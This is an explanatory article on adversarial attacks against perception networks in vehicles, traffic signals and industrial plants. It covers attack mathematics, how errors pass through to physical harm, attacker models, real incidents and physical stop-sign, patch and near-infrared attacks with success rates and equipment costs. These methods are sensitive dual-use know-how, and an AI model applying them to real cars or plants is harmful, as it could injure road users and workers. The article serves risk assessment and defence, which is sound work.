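# Adversarial attacks that could make vehicles, traffic systems and industrial machines cause physical harm

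## How an altered input can lead to an injury

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a neural network produce a wrong output, often by a change too small for a person to notice. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Such networks detect pedestrians and road signs in camera images for cars, and monitor sensor readings in industrial plants for signs of trouble. When a network's output is used to control a car's brakes or a chemical dosing pump, an error may injure somebody. But the output first passes through several other pieces of software and machinery, each of which may correct the error, pass it on or make it worse.

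### The altered input

Write *x* for the input (a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel), *f* for the network and *y* for the correct answer. The network gets *x* right, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. An adversarial example is then *x* + *d*, where *d* is a change from some allowed set *D* and

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*.

The set *D* may contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount, usually written ε. It may instead contain every change confined to one region of the image, which describes a patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers a limited area of the scene. A network that withstands the first kind of change may well fail against the second, so an assessor has to check which *D* a test used and whether a real attacker would stay within it.

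Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early adversarial examples to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Modern research on the subject began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choosing, and for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

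A tiny tailored change to an input can affect a classifier more than a large random one, because the tailored change's small effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, about as many as a grey image 100 pixels square, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker can change each input by 0.01 in either direction. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and 10,000 of them add 1.0. Changes with the opposite signs subtract 1.0, so the attacker can flip any decision whose score was within 1.0 of the threshold.

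If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and the typical size of their sum is 0.0001 multiplied by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01. The aligned change is a hundred times as effective as the random one, though both change each input by the same amount. With a million inputs, it would be a thousand times as effective. Testing a network against ordinary sensor noise therefore tells a manufacturer very little about how it will behave under attack.

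Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. For each input, their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then changes it by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%. Linearity is less well supported as an explanation of why the attack works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image, and found many separate linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. Researchers still dispute why networks are so vulnerable to small changes,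 although the arithmetic above shows how such changes can add up.

In a purely digital attack, the attacker can set each pixel exactly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. When a fast method altered the images by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, the classifier identified 36.4% of the photographed images correctly, compared with 79.8% for photographs of unaltered images. A more finely tuned method was more effective on the digital images, cutting accuracy to 1.0%, but less effective after printing and photographing, when accuracy rose to 60.0%.

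Kurakin and colleagues had not accounted for the effects of the printer or the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that printing destroyed the unadapted attacks. When the search for *d* took printing and photographing into account, the attacks survived, and in many cases the classifier got nothing right. An attack that fails when printed is therefore poor evidence of safety, because the attacker can adapt it. A physical attack is an adversarial example that changes the scene or the signal a sensor receives and leaves the stored data alone. Later researchers made physical attacks out of full-size stop signs.

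### What the attacker knows and touches

The fast gradient sign method requires knowledge of the network's internal parameters. An attack that uses this knowledge is called white-box, and one made without it is called black-box. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the network's general design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, which testers make mainly to see the worst case.

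A black-box attacker has two main routes. One is to submit inputs, observe the outputs and adjust. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which are easy to send to an online service but much harder to make against a moving car. The other is to train or download a substitute network, design a white-box attack on it and try the result on the target. This relies on transfer, which means that an attack designed on one network also works on another.

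Inputs altered to fool one network sometimes fool another, but the success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one small network, then tested them on a second that differed only in having layers twice as wide; 6.6% fooled it. Digits altered to fool a much cruder classifier, which required larger changes, fooled the same second network 47% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app running a different classifier with some of their printed images, but this was a demonstration and they did not measure a rate. Keeping a network's parameters secret therefore makes an attack less certain to work but does not rule it out.

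Altering a network's inputs is one of several ways to make it fail. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data from which the network learns. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that teaches the network to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, so the attacker has to interfere during training and again later to show the trigger. Attackers can also use ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the computer that runs the network, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity.

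In industrial plants, these categories overlap. An attacker may first have to break into the plant's data links by ordinary means to feed false readings to a model, and only the choice of false values makes the result an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a poisoning risk specific to plants. Operators often retrain the models that detect attacks on data from the running plant, because the equipment slowly changes. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during that period can teach the model to ignore a real attack later.

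### From the sensor to the physical event

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera takes perhaps 30 images, or frames, a second. A neural network called an object detector marks each object it finds with a box and a label. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates where each object is heading. A planner chooses a path and speed, a controller turns these into steering and braking commands, and the actuators (the brakes, motor and steering rack) move the car. The camera then takes its next image from a slightly different place. This is a closed loop, meaning that the machine's actions change what it senses next.

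The tracker is the first stage that can keep a detection error from having further effects. Detectors occasionally miss objects even without an attack, so a tracker keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting in which the tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds. If an attack fools the detector in 98% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. The chance is much higher if the tracker drops objects sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives values of six frames for Baidu Apollo and five for Autoware, two well-known driving programs. The same attack has about a 90% chance of five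 successes in a row. The tracker's memory also does not help if the detector has never seen the object for long enough to start a track.

An object tracker can make a detection error grow. Jia and colleagues found that shifting an object's bounding box slightly works better for an attacker than erasing it. The tracker treats the shift as motion, assigns the object a false velocity and predicts that it will be further along in the next frame. When the detector recovers, the real object no longer matches its own track. On recorded driving video, shifting the box for three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while erasing it for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. A parked car could then seem to pull out in front of the vehicle for up to two seconds, long enough to trigger an emergency stop. An attack can also make a real car ahead drop out of the track list, but only for about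 0.2 seconds unless the attack continues. A vehicle at 30 mph travels less than three metres in that time, so under these settings the false movement seems the greater danger.

Simple rules later in the driving software may override the network's output. Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patches in a driving simulator and tested them on three complete driving programs. Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane changed the network's predicted path, but the car stayed in its lane because other parts of the software corrected the command. One of these was a rule that falls back on the satellite-navigation route when the predicted path strays too far from it. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three programs, and a rule that compares directions cannot correct a false command to brake.

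The last factor is stopping distance. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time if an error clears up 30 metres from the stop line, but not if it clears up at 10 metres. The car's approach mostly favours the defender, since the sign fills more of the image and attacks generally succeed less often at close range.

A water plant has the same chain with different parts, but the machine-learning model is often outside it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes where plants use machine learning. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At the supervisory levels above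 them, models mostly flag early signs of equipment trouble and advise the operators.

In an invented plant, a sensor reports the depth of a storage tank to a controller that runs the inlet pump. If an attacker makes the sensor read 20 centimetres low, the controller will hold the water 20 centimetres too high, which causes no overflow in a tank with half a metre to spare. The error would keep growing if the controller instead ignored the depth and matched the inflow to a neural network's estimate of how much water customers are using, about 100 cubic metres an hour. If the attacker raised that estimate by 2%, the tank would gain two cubic metres an hour, or 48 in a day, and nothing in the control loop would correct the level. The harm from chlorine overdosing also depends on how long the error lasts, since a large tank dilutes a minute of overdosing, but six hours of it may reach the taps.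 A float switch wired directly to the pump would stop the overflow whatever the network estimated, but it would not correct the chlorine dose.

If the plant's network is an anomaly detector, a model that raises an alarm when sensor readings depart from normal operation, its most dangerous error is failing to raise the alarm. A concealment attack falsifies some of the readings so that the detector misses a real disturbance. The attack leads to damage only if something else is going wrong in the plant and the operators miss it too. CISA warns that they might, because people who rely heavily on an AI system can overlook safety information that the system has missed. False alarms also cause needless shutdowns and distract staff.

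Because an error may fade or grow at any of these links, two different measurements are called "attack success". Component-level success is how often the attack makes the network's own output wrong. System-level success is how often it makes the whole machine do something unsafe, such as crossing a stop line or overfilling a tank. System-level success is still not a count of injuries, because a car can run a stop sign at an empty junction without hurting anyone. The two rates can differ widely. Of the published stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced, the most effective fooled its detector 71.2% of the time but never made the car cross the line at ordinary speeds in simulation. Patches redesigned around the car's braking distance often did make it cross. Most of the literature reports only component-level success. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on and defences of self-driving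 software, found component-level tests in 90.5% of the works it covered and system-level tests of any kind in 16 out of 63.

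## Identifying the dangerous errors and the plausible attackers

An assessor starts from an injury and works backwards, because a car's object detector produces thousands of boxes and labels a minute and nobody can examine every way each might be wrong. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing because it braked too late. It braked too late because the planner's list of nearby objects did not include her. The detector had either never found her or lost her for longer than the tracker retains undetected objects. The assessor then adds a speed, a distance and a duration to define a testable error, such as the detector missing a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in the car's path for more than a second while the car is travelling at 30 mph.

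*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that safety standards for autonomous machines already stress finding the inputs that matter for safety and tracing how particular errors make the whole system fail. The car industry's ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could occur (exposure) and by how easily people could still avoid the harm (controllability). Engineers usually estimate exposure from how often a situation arises by chance. But an attacker can choose the place and time, such as a particular junction at the end of the school day, so an assessor should not discount a hazard because the situation is rare.

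The table below applies the method to four machines. The speeds, distances and rates are invented, though ordinary for such equipment.

| Setting | Wrong output | Physical event | Barrier still standing | Time left to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detector misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead | Car travelling at 30 mph hits the pedestrian | Emergency braking that uses radar; a human driver, if there is one | About 1 second before the car can no longer stop |
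| Traffic signal | Camera counter misses the queue on a motorway exit | Green light is too short, the queue backs up onto the motorway and a fast car runs into it | Maximum waiting time in the signal controller; drivers' own braking | 10 minutes, if the exit has room for 50 more cars and the queue grows by 5 a minute |
| Process plant | Anomaly detector rates falsified temperature readings as normal | Reactor overheats and bursts | Separate temperature switch that cuts the heating; pressure relief valve | 20 minutes, if the reactor is 40 °C below its limit and warms by 2 °C a minute |
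| Robot arm | Person detector misses a hand in the work area | Arm crushes the hand | Light beams that stop the motors when something breaks them; a limit on the arm's force | Under half a second, if the hand is 50 cm away and the arm moves at 1 metre a second |

The traffic-signal row concerns a queue because a wrong vehicle count should not be able to give two crossing roads a green light at once. If both roads do get a green light, a separate device called a conflict monitor sets the lights flashing.

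A barrier helps only if it still works during the attack. A patch that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not affect radar, but if the emergency brake relies on the same camera, the brake will miss the pedestrian too. For the same reason, the reactor's temperature switch needs its own sensor. Before counting a barrier, an assessor has to find out which sensors it relies on.

### Why the same error can be trivial or fatal

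Most wrong outputs hurt nobody. If a detector labels a van as a lorry, the car keeps its distance either way, and a pedestrian it misses on the far pavement may never step into the road. Even a missed stop sign often has no consequence. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a covered sign will still sense the cross traffic and brake for it. This protection is weaker where a wall or a parked lorry blocks the view of the crossing road.

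The danger of an error also depends largely on speed and distance. If the detector loses a pedestrian for one second while the car is travelling at 30 mph, the car covers about 13 metres in that time. It still has plenty of room to stop if she was 60 metres away when the lapse began, but if she was 20 metres away, it has about 7 metres left and needs 15 to stop. At 5 mph, the car covers only about two metres during the same lapse, and any collision has one thirty-sixth of the energy of one at 30 mph.

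The danger of a false detection also depends on the situation. Braking for a pedestrian who is not there jolts the passengers on an empty street, but could kill them on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine warned in CleanTechnica's *UCI Researchers* (2022) that a box, a bicycle or a traffic cone at the roadside may be enough to make a driverless car stop dangerously on a freeway off-ramp.

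An attack's average success rate over a set of test images does not show whether it works at distances where the car has no time to recover. An attack that works only at one such distance may have a low average and still be more dangerous than an attack with a high average that works only where the car has time to recover.

### Specifying the attacker

Whether someone could cause a dangerous error depends on who the attacker is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised papers on defences for rarely describing a realistic attacker. They proposed that researchers state the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether the contest repeats.

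An attacker may want one particular error or any error at all. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) divides attacks on driving networks into those that hide a real object, those that create a false one and those that change an object's label. The first two are usually called hiding and appearing attacks. An attacker who wants to halt a robotaxi fleet needs only an appearing attack that works occasionally, while one who wants a car to hit a pedestrian needs a hiding attack that lasts through the final approach.

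Who could carry out an attack depends on access and equipment. A roadside is open to anyone, while few people can reach a plant's data network. Chakraborty and Chen describe a laser attack that has a high success rate but needs about $10,000 of equipment, which is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street.

Attackers succeed much more often when they know the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an evaluation in which white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, succeeded 100% of the time, compared with at most 33% for attackers with imperfect knowledge. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against most businesses, except through products that customers take home, because a determined customer can extract the model from the software. That exception covers privately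 owned cars, but a robotaxi's computer stays with the operator, so an outsider would have to steal the model or develop the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring.

The number of tries depends on whether the attacker cares which car fails. An attacker who targets one car may get only one try, while one who leaves a patch at a junction gets a new try with every passing car. If the patch makes 1% of passing cars do something unsafe, and each pass is an independent trial, the chance of at least one unsafe event among 500 cars is above 99%. A success rate that looks negligible in a test report may therefore be unacceptable for a large fleet.

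The attacker may also need to avoid notice, but the alteration seldom has to be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling case. A patch on a road sign, for example, only has to pass for a sticker or graffiti until enough cars have driven by.

The defender sometimes benefits from moving second, because the manufacturer can update the network after the attacker has put up a printed pattern, which cannot change. Raff and colleagues suggest that even retraining every three months shortens an attack's useful life. The attacker can still study the new version and print a new pattern, so an update's protection is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly the attacker can get the new software.

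### Would a real attacker bother with a computed pattern?

Somebody who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes no knowledge of machine learning, defeats every detector and works in any light and from any angle. Designing a subtle pattern that fools a detector takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the network in the car. Manufacturers have to design for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions never had one. Making a detector resist subtle patterns could make the car more dangerous if the detector then missed unaltered signs more often.

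Drawing on three industry case studies, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued more broadly in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not made adversarial examples a priority. Gradients are the calculations behind the fast gradient sign method. The researchers could not identify any real attacker who had computed them, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects computer break-ins, where outsiders can neither see the model nor freely query it. That reasoning applies poorly to cars, because an attacker can buy one.

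Raff and colleagues put the sceptical view into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust one makes no more mistakes under attack than otherwise. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only when

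*A* × *p* > *z*.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, a robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it makes more errors overall. Attackers surely supply a far smaller share of inputs on a road, so the standard model seems the better choice there.

But errors on the road do not all cost the same. If an attacker's error costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the same model gives a break-even point of

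*k* = (1 − *p*) × *z* / (*p* × (*A* − *z*)).

If one input in a million is hostile and the loss is one percentage point, *k* is about 10,600. That is a high threshold, but perhaps not an absurd one for a car, since most ordinary errors do no harm and an attacker would choose one that kills. The answer depends almost entirely on *p*, the share of inputs that are hostile, which nobody has measured.

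An attacker can find adversarial examples without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Gradients make the search faster, so a tester who uses them may find in an afternoon the same adversarial examples that a patient amateur would find by trial and error.

Crude attacks also have limits. A bag over a stop sign affects human drivers too, and somebody will soon report it. A pattern that only machines misread can stay up longer, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change is easier to deny. Their argument is strongest for road signs, since an attacker cannot put a bag over a moving lorry to make the car behind run into it.

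Some computed patterns also take little skill to use, because one expert can design a patch that many others print. Chakraborty and Chen scored the eight types of physical attack they found in 56 papers by how likely a real attacker would be to use them, considering cost, concealment and ease of use. Printed pictures of objects such as pedestrians, which need no computation, were among the three most likely types, but so were patches and camouflage coatings that cover a whole vehicle. The scores are a first attempt and depend on the researchers' choice of measures, but they suggest that crude and sophisticated attacks are less distinct than the sceptics claim.

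Raff and colleagues argue that as companies close the easier routes, an adversarial attack will eventually become the one that takes the least effort. They advise governments in particular to prepare, since governments' adversaries include other states. For a car or a plant today, it makes sense to first test how the machine handles a bag, a poster or a knocked-over sign, because work on subtle patterns won't fix a machine that fails those tests.

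### The record outside the laboratory

Searches of incident databases and of news from 2025 and 2026 turned up no confirmed injury from an adversarial example. The most systematic count is in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024), which searched six public databases in November 2023 for real events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and did demonstrable harm. Six incidents met every criterion. In one, trolls taught a Microsoft chatbot to post hate speech, and in another, fraudsters got past the facial recognition of a Chinese tax system and took $77 million. None of the six involved a vehicle or a physical injury.

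Another 27 incidents met three of the criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm, and attacks on autonomous vehicles appear only among such partial or uncertain matches. For example, *Incident 159* in the AI Incident Database concerns security researchers who interfered with a Tesla's lane recognition in 2019. The database's editors later downgraded it to an "issue" because it did not meet their criteria for an incident. Another report in the database describes laser interference that made simulated vehicles drive towards pedestrians.

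The databases may well miss cases. Tuovinen and Halunen note that companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations, that reports may sit in private files and that a keyword search may overlook them. Physical attacks are even harder to confirm. If somebody removes an adversarial patch after a crash, investigators may find only that the car missed a sign, which also happens without an attack. The lack of recorded cases is decent evidence that such injuries are uncommon, but it doesn't show much about what a capable attacker could do.

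Crude interference with robotaxis, by contrast, does happen. Vezess' *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024), a Hungarian report, describes an influencer who made Waymo's driverless cars stop by standing at the roadside in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Gilmer and colleagues had listed road-sign shirts as a problem six years earlier. The detector arguably identified the stop sign correctly, and the mistake was stopping for a sign on a shirt. In Atlanta in 2026, residents tired of empty Waymo cars put a children's plastic road sign at the entrance to their dead-end street, and eight cars got stuck, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*. It is unclear whether a network misread the toy sign or the cars could not plan a way around it.

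A routing fault, not an attacker, caused the procession of cars that annoyed the residents, up to 50 in an hour. An assessor should record such failures separately from attacks. The same applies to a Waymo that met a line of police cars holding back traffic on a Californian freeway. Focus.ua's *Автопілот не захотів стояти в заторі* reports that it treated the police cars as ordinary obstacles and tried to slip between them until an officer blocked its path. Nobody had altered anything that the car sensed. Accidents like this don't indicate how often people attack cars, but a would-be attacker can learn from them which situations a car handles badly.

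The clearest recent trial of a computed pattern outside a laboratory targeted roadside cameras rather than a driving system. Security researcher Bill Swearingen wanted to hide vehicles from the cameras of Flock, a company whose systems read number plates and identify cars by make and colour. In August 2026, he wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference. The camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*. Swearingen said this proved the pattern effective, TechSpot reported, but Carscoops cautioned that it was a single test.

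Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), a fuller account published the next month, reported less favorable results. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said it saves a picture only when its confidence is above 75%, so the wrap had to lower the score by at least 15 points. The camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was covered. It failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

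Finding the pattern took 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen said in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others. A success against Flock's software is therefore poor evidence that a driverless car would miss the Yaris, especially one that also has radar.

The wrap adds people who intend no harm to the list of plausible attackers. Swearingen also sells T-shirts and sweatshirts with patterns meant to confuse 11 vision models at once. If one of those patterns also worked against a car's pedestrian detector, it would endanger the wearer. The press reports mention no test of the clothing against a driving system.

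## Testing the perception network with physical attacks

Swearingen's drive past the Flock camera tested one pattern on one camera. A driverless car photographs a road sign dozens of times as it approaches, from changing distances and angles, and the light differs from day to day. Testers therefore have to design an attack for these varying conditions and measure how often it works across them, because a pattern designed for a single photograph usually fails in the next one.

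### Designing an attack for many views at once

The standard method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. "Expectation" is the mathematical term for an average, and a transformation is anything that changes the picture between the attacker's design and the network's input. The method searches for the altered pattern *x*′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

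E<sub>*t*∼*T*</sub> [ log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · dist(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is the original pattern, *y*\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *T* is a collection of viewing conditions with their probabilities. Each *t* is one condition drawn from *T*, such as a sign 20 metres away, turned by 10 degrees, on a dull day, printed slightly too red. The network receives *t*(*x*′).

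The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Using the logarithm gives higher scores to patterns that work from every view. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from half the views and 0.01 from the rest, while another gives it 0.5 from every view. Both probabilities average 0.5, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first pattern and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher.

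The second term measures how different the altered pattern looks from the original under the same condition. λ sets the weight of that difference, and a small λ produces a stronger but more conspicuous pattern. The E in front denotes the average over *T*. No computer can try every condition, so the search uses a new random sample at each step and improves the pattern on those conditions.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D-printed objects, photographing each one 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled an altered toy turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in only 2%. It labelled an altered baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

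An attacker generally has to make a larger change for the attack to work in a wider range of conditions. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe adversarial changes as imperceptible to human eyes. That is true of many digital attacks, but the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that physical attacks on detectors need changes large enough for the camera to capture. Such changes are easy to see on a road sign's plain, uniform design.

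### The stop-sign experiments and the dispute about them

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a similar method to try to make a network read full-size stop signs as 45 mph speed limit signs. They took some of their viewing conditions from real photographs, because computed distortions can miss physical effects. They also confined the changes to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

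The researchers first photographed the signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. A poster covering the whole sign and a set of black and white stickers each fooled the network from all 15. Stickers arranged as graffiti lettering worked from 10, and four of the five failures were at the closest distance. The researchers then drove towards the signs from about 76 metres away at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth video frame. The poster fooled the network in all of these frames, and the black and white stickers did so in 84.8%. Stickers of the same type fooled a second network, trained mainly on German signs, from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

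These networks had a simpler task than a car's perception network. They were classifiers, which label a picture of a single object, and the researchers had cut the sign out of every frame by hand. The first network distinguished only 17 kinds of sign. When the researchers cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the label the researchers intended about 70% of the time on the first network and 60% on the second.

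Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that moving cameras would defeat such attacks, because a pattern that works from one distance fails from another. A car driving towards an altered sign would therefore read most frames correctly. They printed altered stop signs on office paper, photographed them from half a metre and from 1.5 metres, and ran the YOLO detector on the photographs. At half a metre, it found 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered by one of the stronger methods. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

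That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Lu and colleagues had not designed their patterns to work over a range of distances, so they showed that existing attacks failed but did not rule out a better one. At 1.5 metres, the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017) raised a second, stronger objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos: YOLO, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues pointed out that cropping a picture tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself,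 and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so a pattern also has to work when the box is misaligned. They concluded that nobody had shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) themselves fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but only by making large changes.

Two fuller replies followed in 2018. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) used expectation over transformation to attack the Faster R-CNN detector. They put a real stop sign beside an altered one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame. One altered sign, designed to be detected as a person, appeared in 405 frames. The detector classified it as a stop sign in one frame and as a person in 190, and found nothing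 there in the other 214.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that instead hides the stop sign from the YOLO object detector. The version of YOLO tested scores 1,805 possible boxes in each image, and the attack has to keep the stop-sign score of every box below the detection threshold. The search therefore reduced the highest of those scores while moving and rotating the sign at random within the image. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers.

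So camera movement does not defeat an attack designed to withstand it. But Lu and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier is little evidence that an attack will fool a detector, and the patterns that beat detectors were conspicuous. Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 test also left out the most important part of the approach. They started recording nine metres from the sign, but a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. If the detector had found the sign before the recording began, the car might already have been braking.

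### Printed patterns since 2025

Research on printed attacks has moved towards patterns that people overlook and that work on unfamiliar networks. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to the edge of the sign because drivers look mostly at the middle. They report a top success rate above 90%, but this was against classifiers rather than detectors. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put natural-looking patches in front of a small model car. The patches lowered the detector's confidence score for the stop sign at every distance, patch size and position they tried. A detector still reports the sign if the score stays above its threshold, so an assessor would need to know how often the score fell below it.

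The strongest recent printed attack makes a network detect signs that do not exist. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to produce pictures that people see as logos or graffiti but that a network detects as a chosen road sign. The attacker does not need to touch a real sign, because the picture can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a lorry. The attack succeeded in an average of 83.3% of physical trials across different distances, angles, light conditions and types of sign. Eykholt and colleagues' first attempt at this kind of attack, in 2018, worked in 25% to 79% of frames, within three metres of the stickers.

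Results can depend heavily on the type of sign. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, an image generator that relied only on its training succeeded 82.2% of the time with stop signs but 14.6% with Chinese speed-limit signs, which are rare in its training pictures. Testing only stop signs would not have revealed this weakness. Ma and colleagues added ways of steering the generator's style to overcome it.

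### Attacks with light

Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which human eyes cannot see. Manufacturers often leave out the filter that would block it, partly because the filter makes the camera worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto road signs from two metres away with equipment that cost less than $50. Earlier infrared attacks needed lasers or projectors costing thousands of dollars or more.

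In outdoor tests with a stationary camera, 80% to 100% of the patterns worked, depending on the wrong output they were designed to produce. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames. The attacker did not know the network's parameters but could submit images and read its scores, which might require access to a similar car's diagnostic port. An attacker without that access would have to design the patterns on a different network. In digital tests among four classifiers, patterns designed on one fooled another 56% to 77% of the time.

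The attack depends heavily on darkness, because daylight drowns the projected pattern. Zimmer and colleagues did their physical tests at about 1,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on the sign. They simulated other levels for a pattern meant to turn a stop sign into a speed limit:

| Light on the sign (lux) | Attack success on German signs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.2% |
| 3,000 | 57.2% |
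| 4,000 | 15.1% |
| 5,000 | 1.3% |

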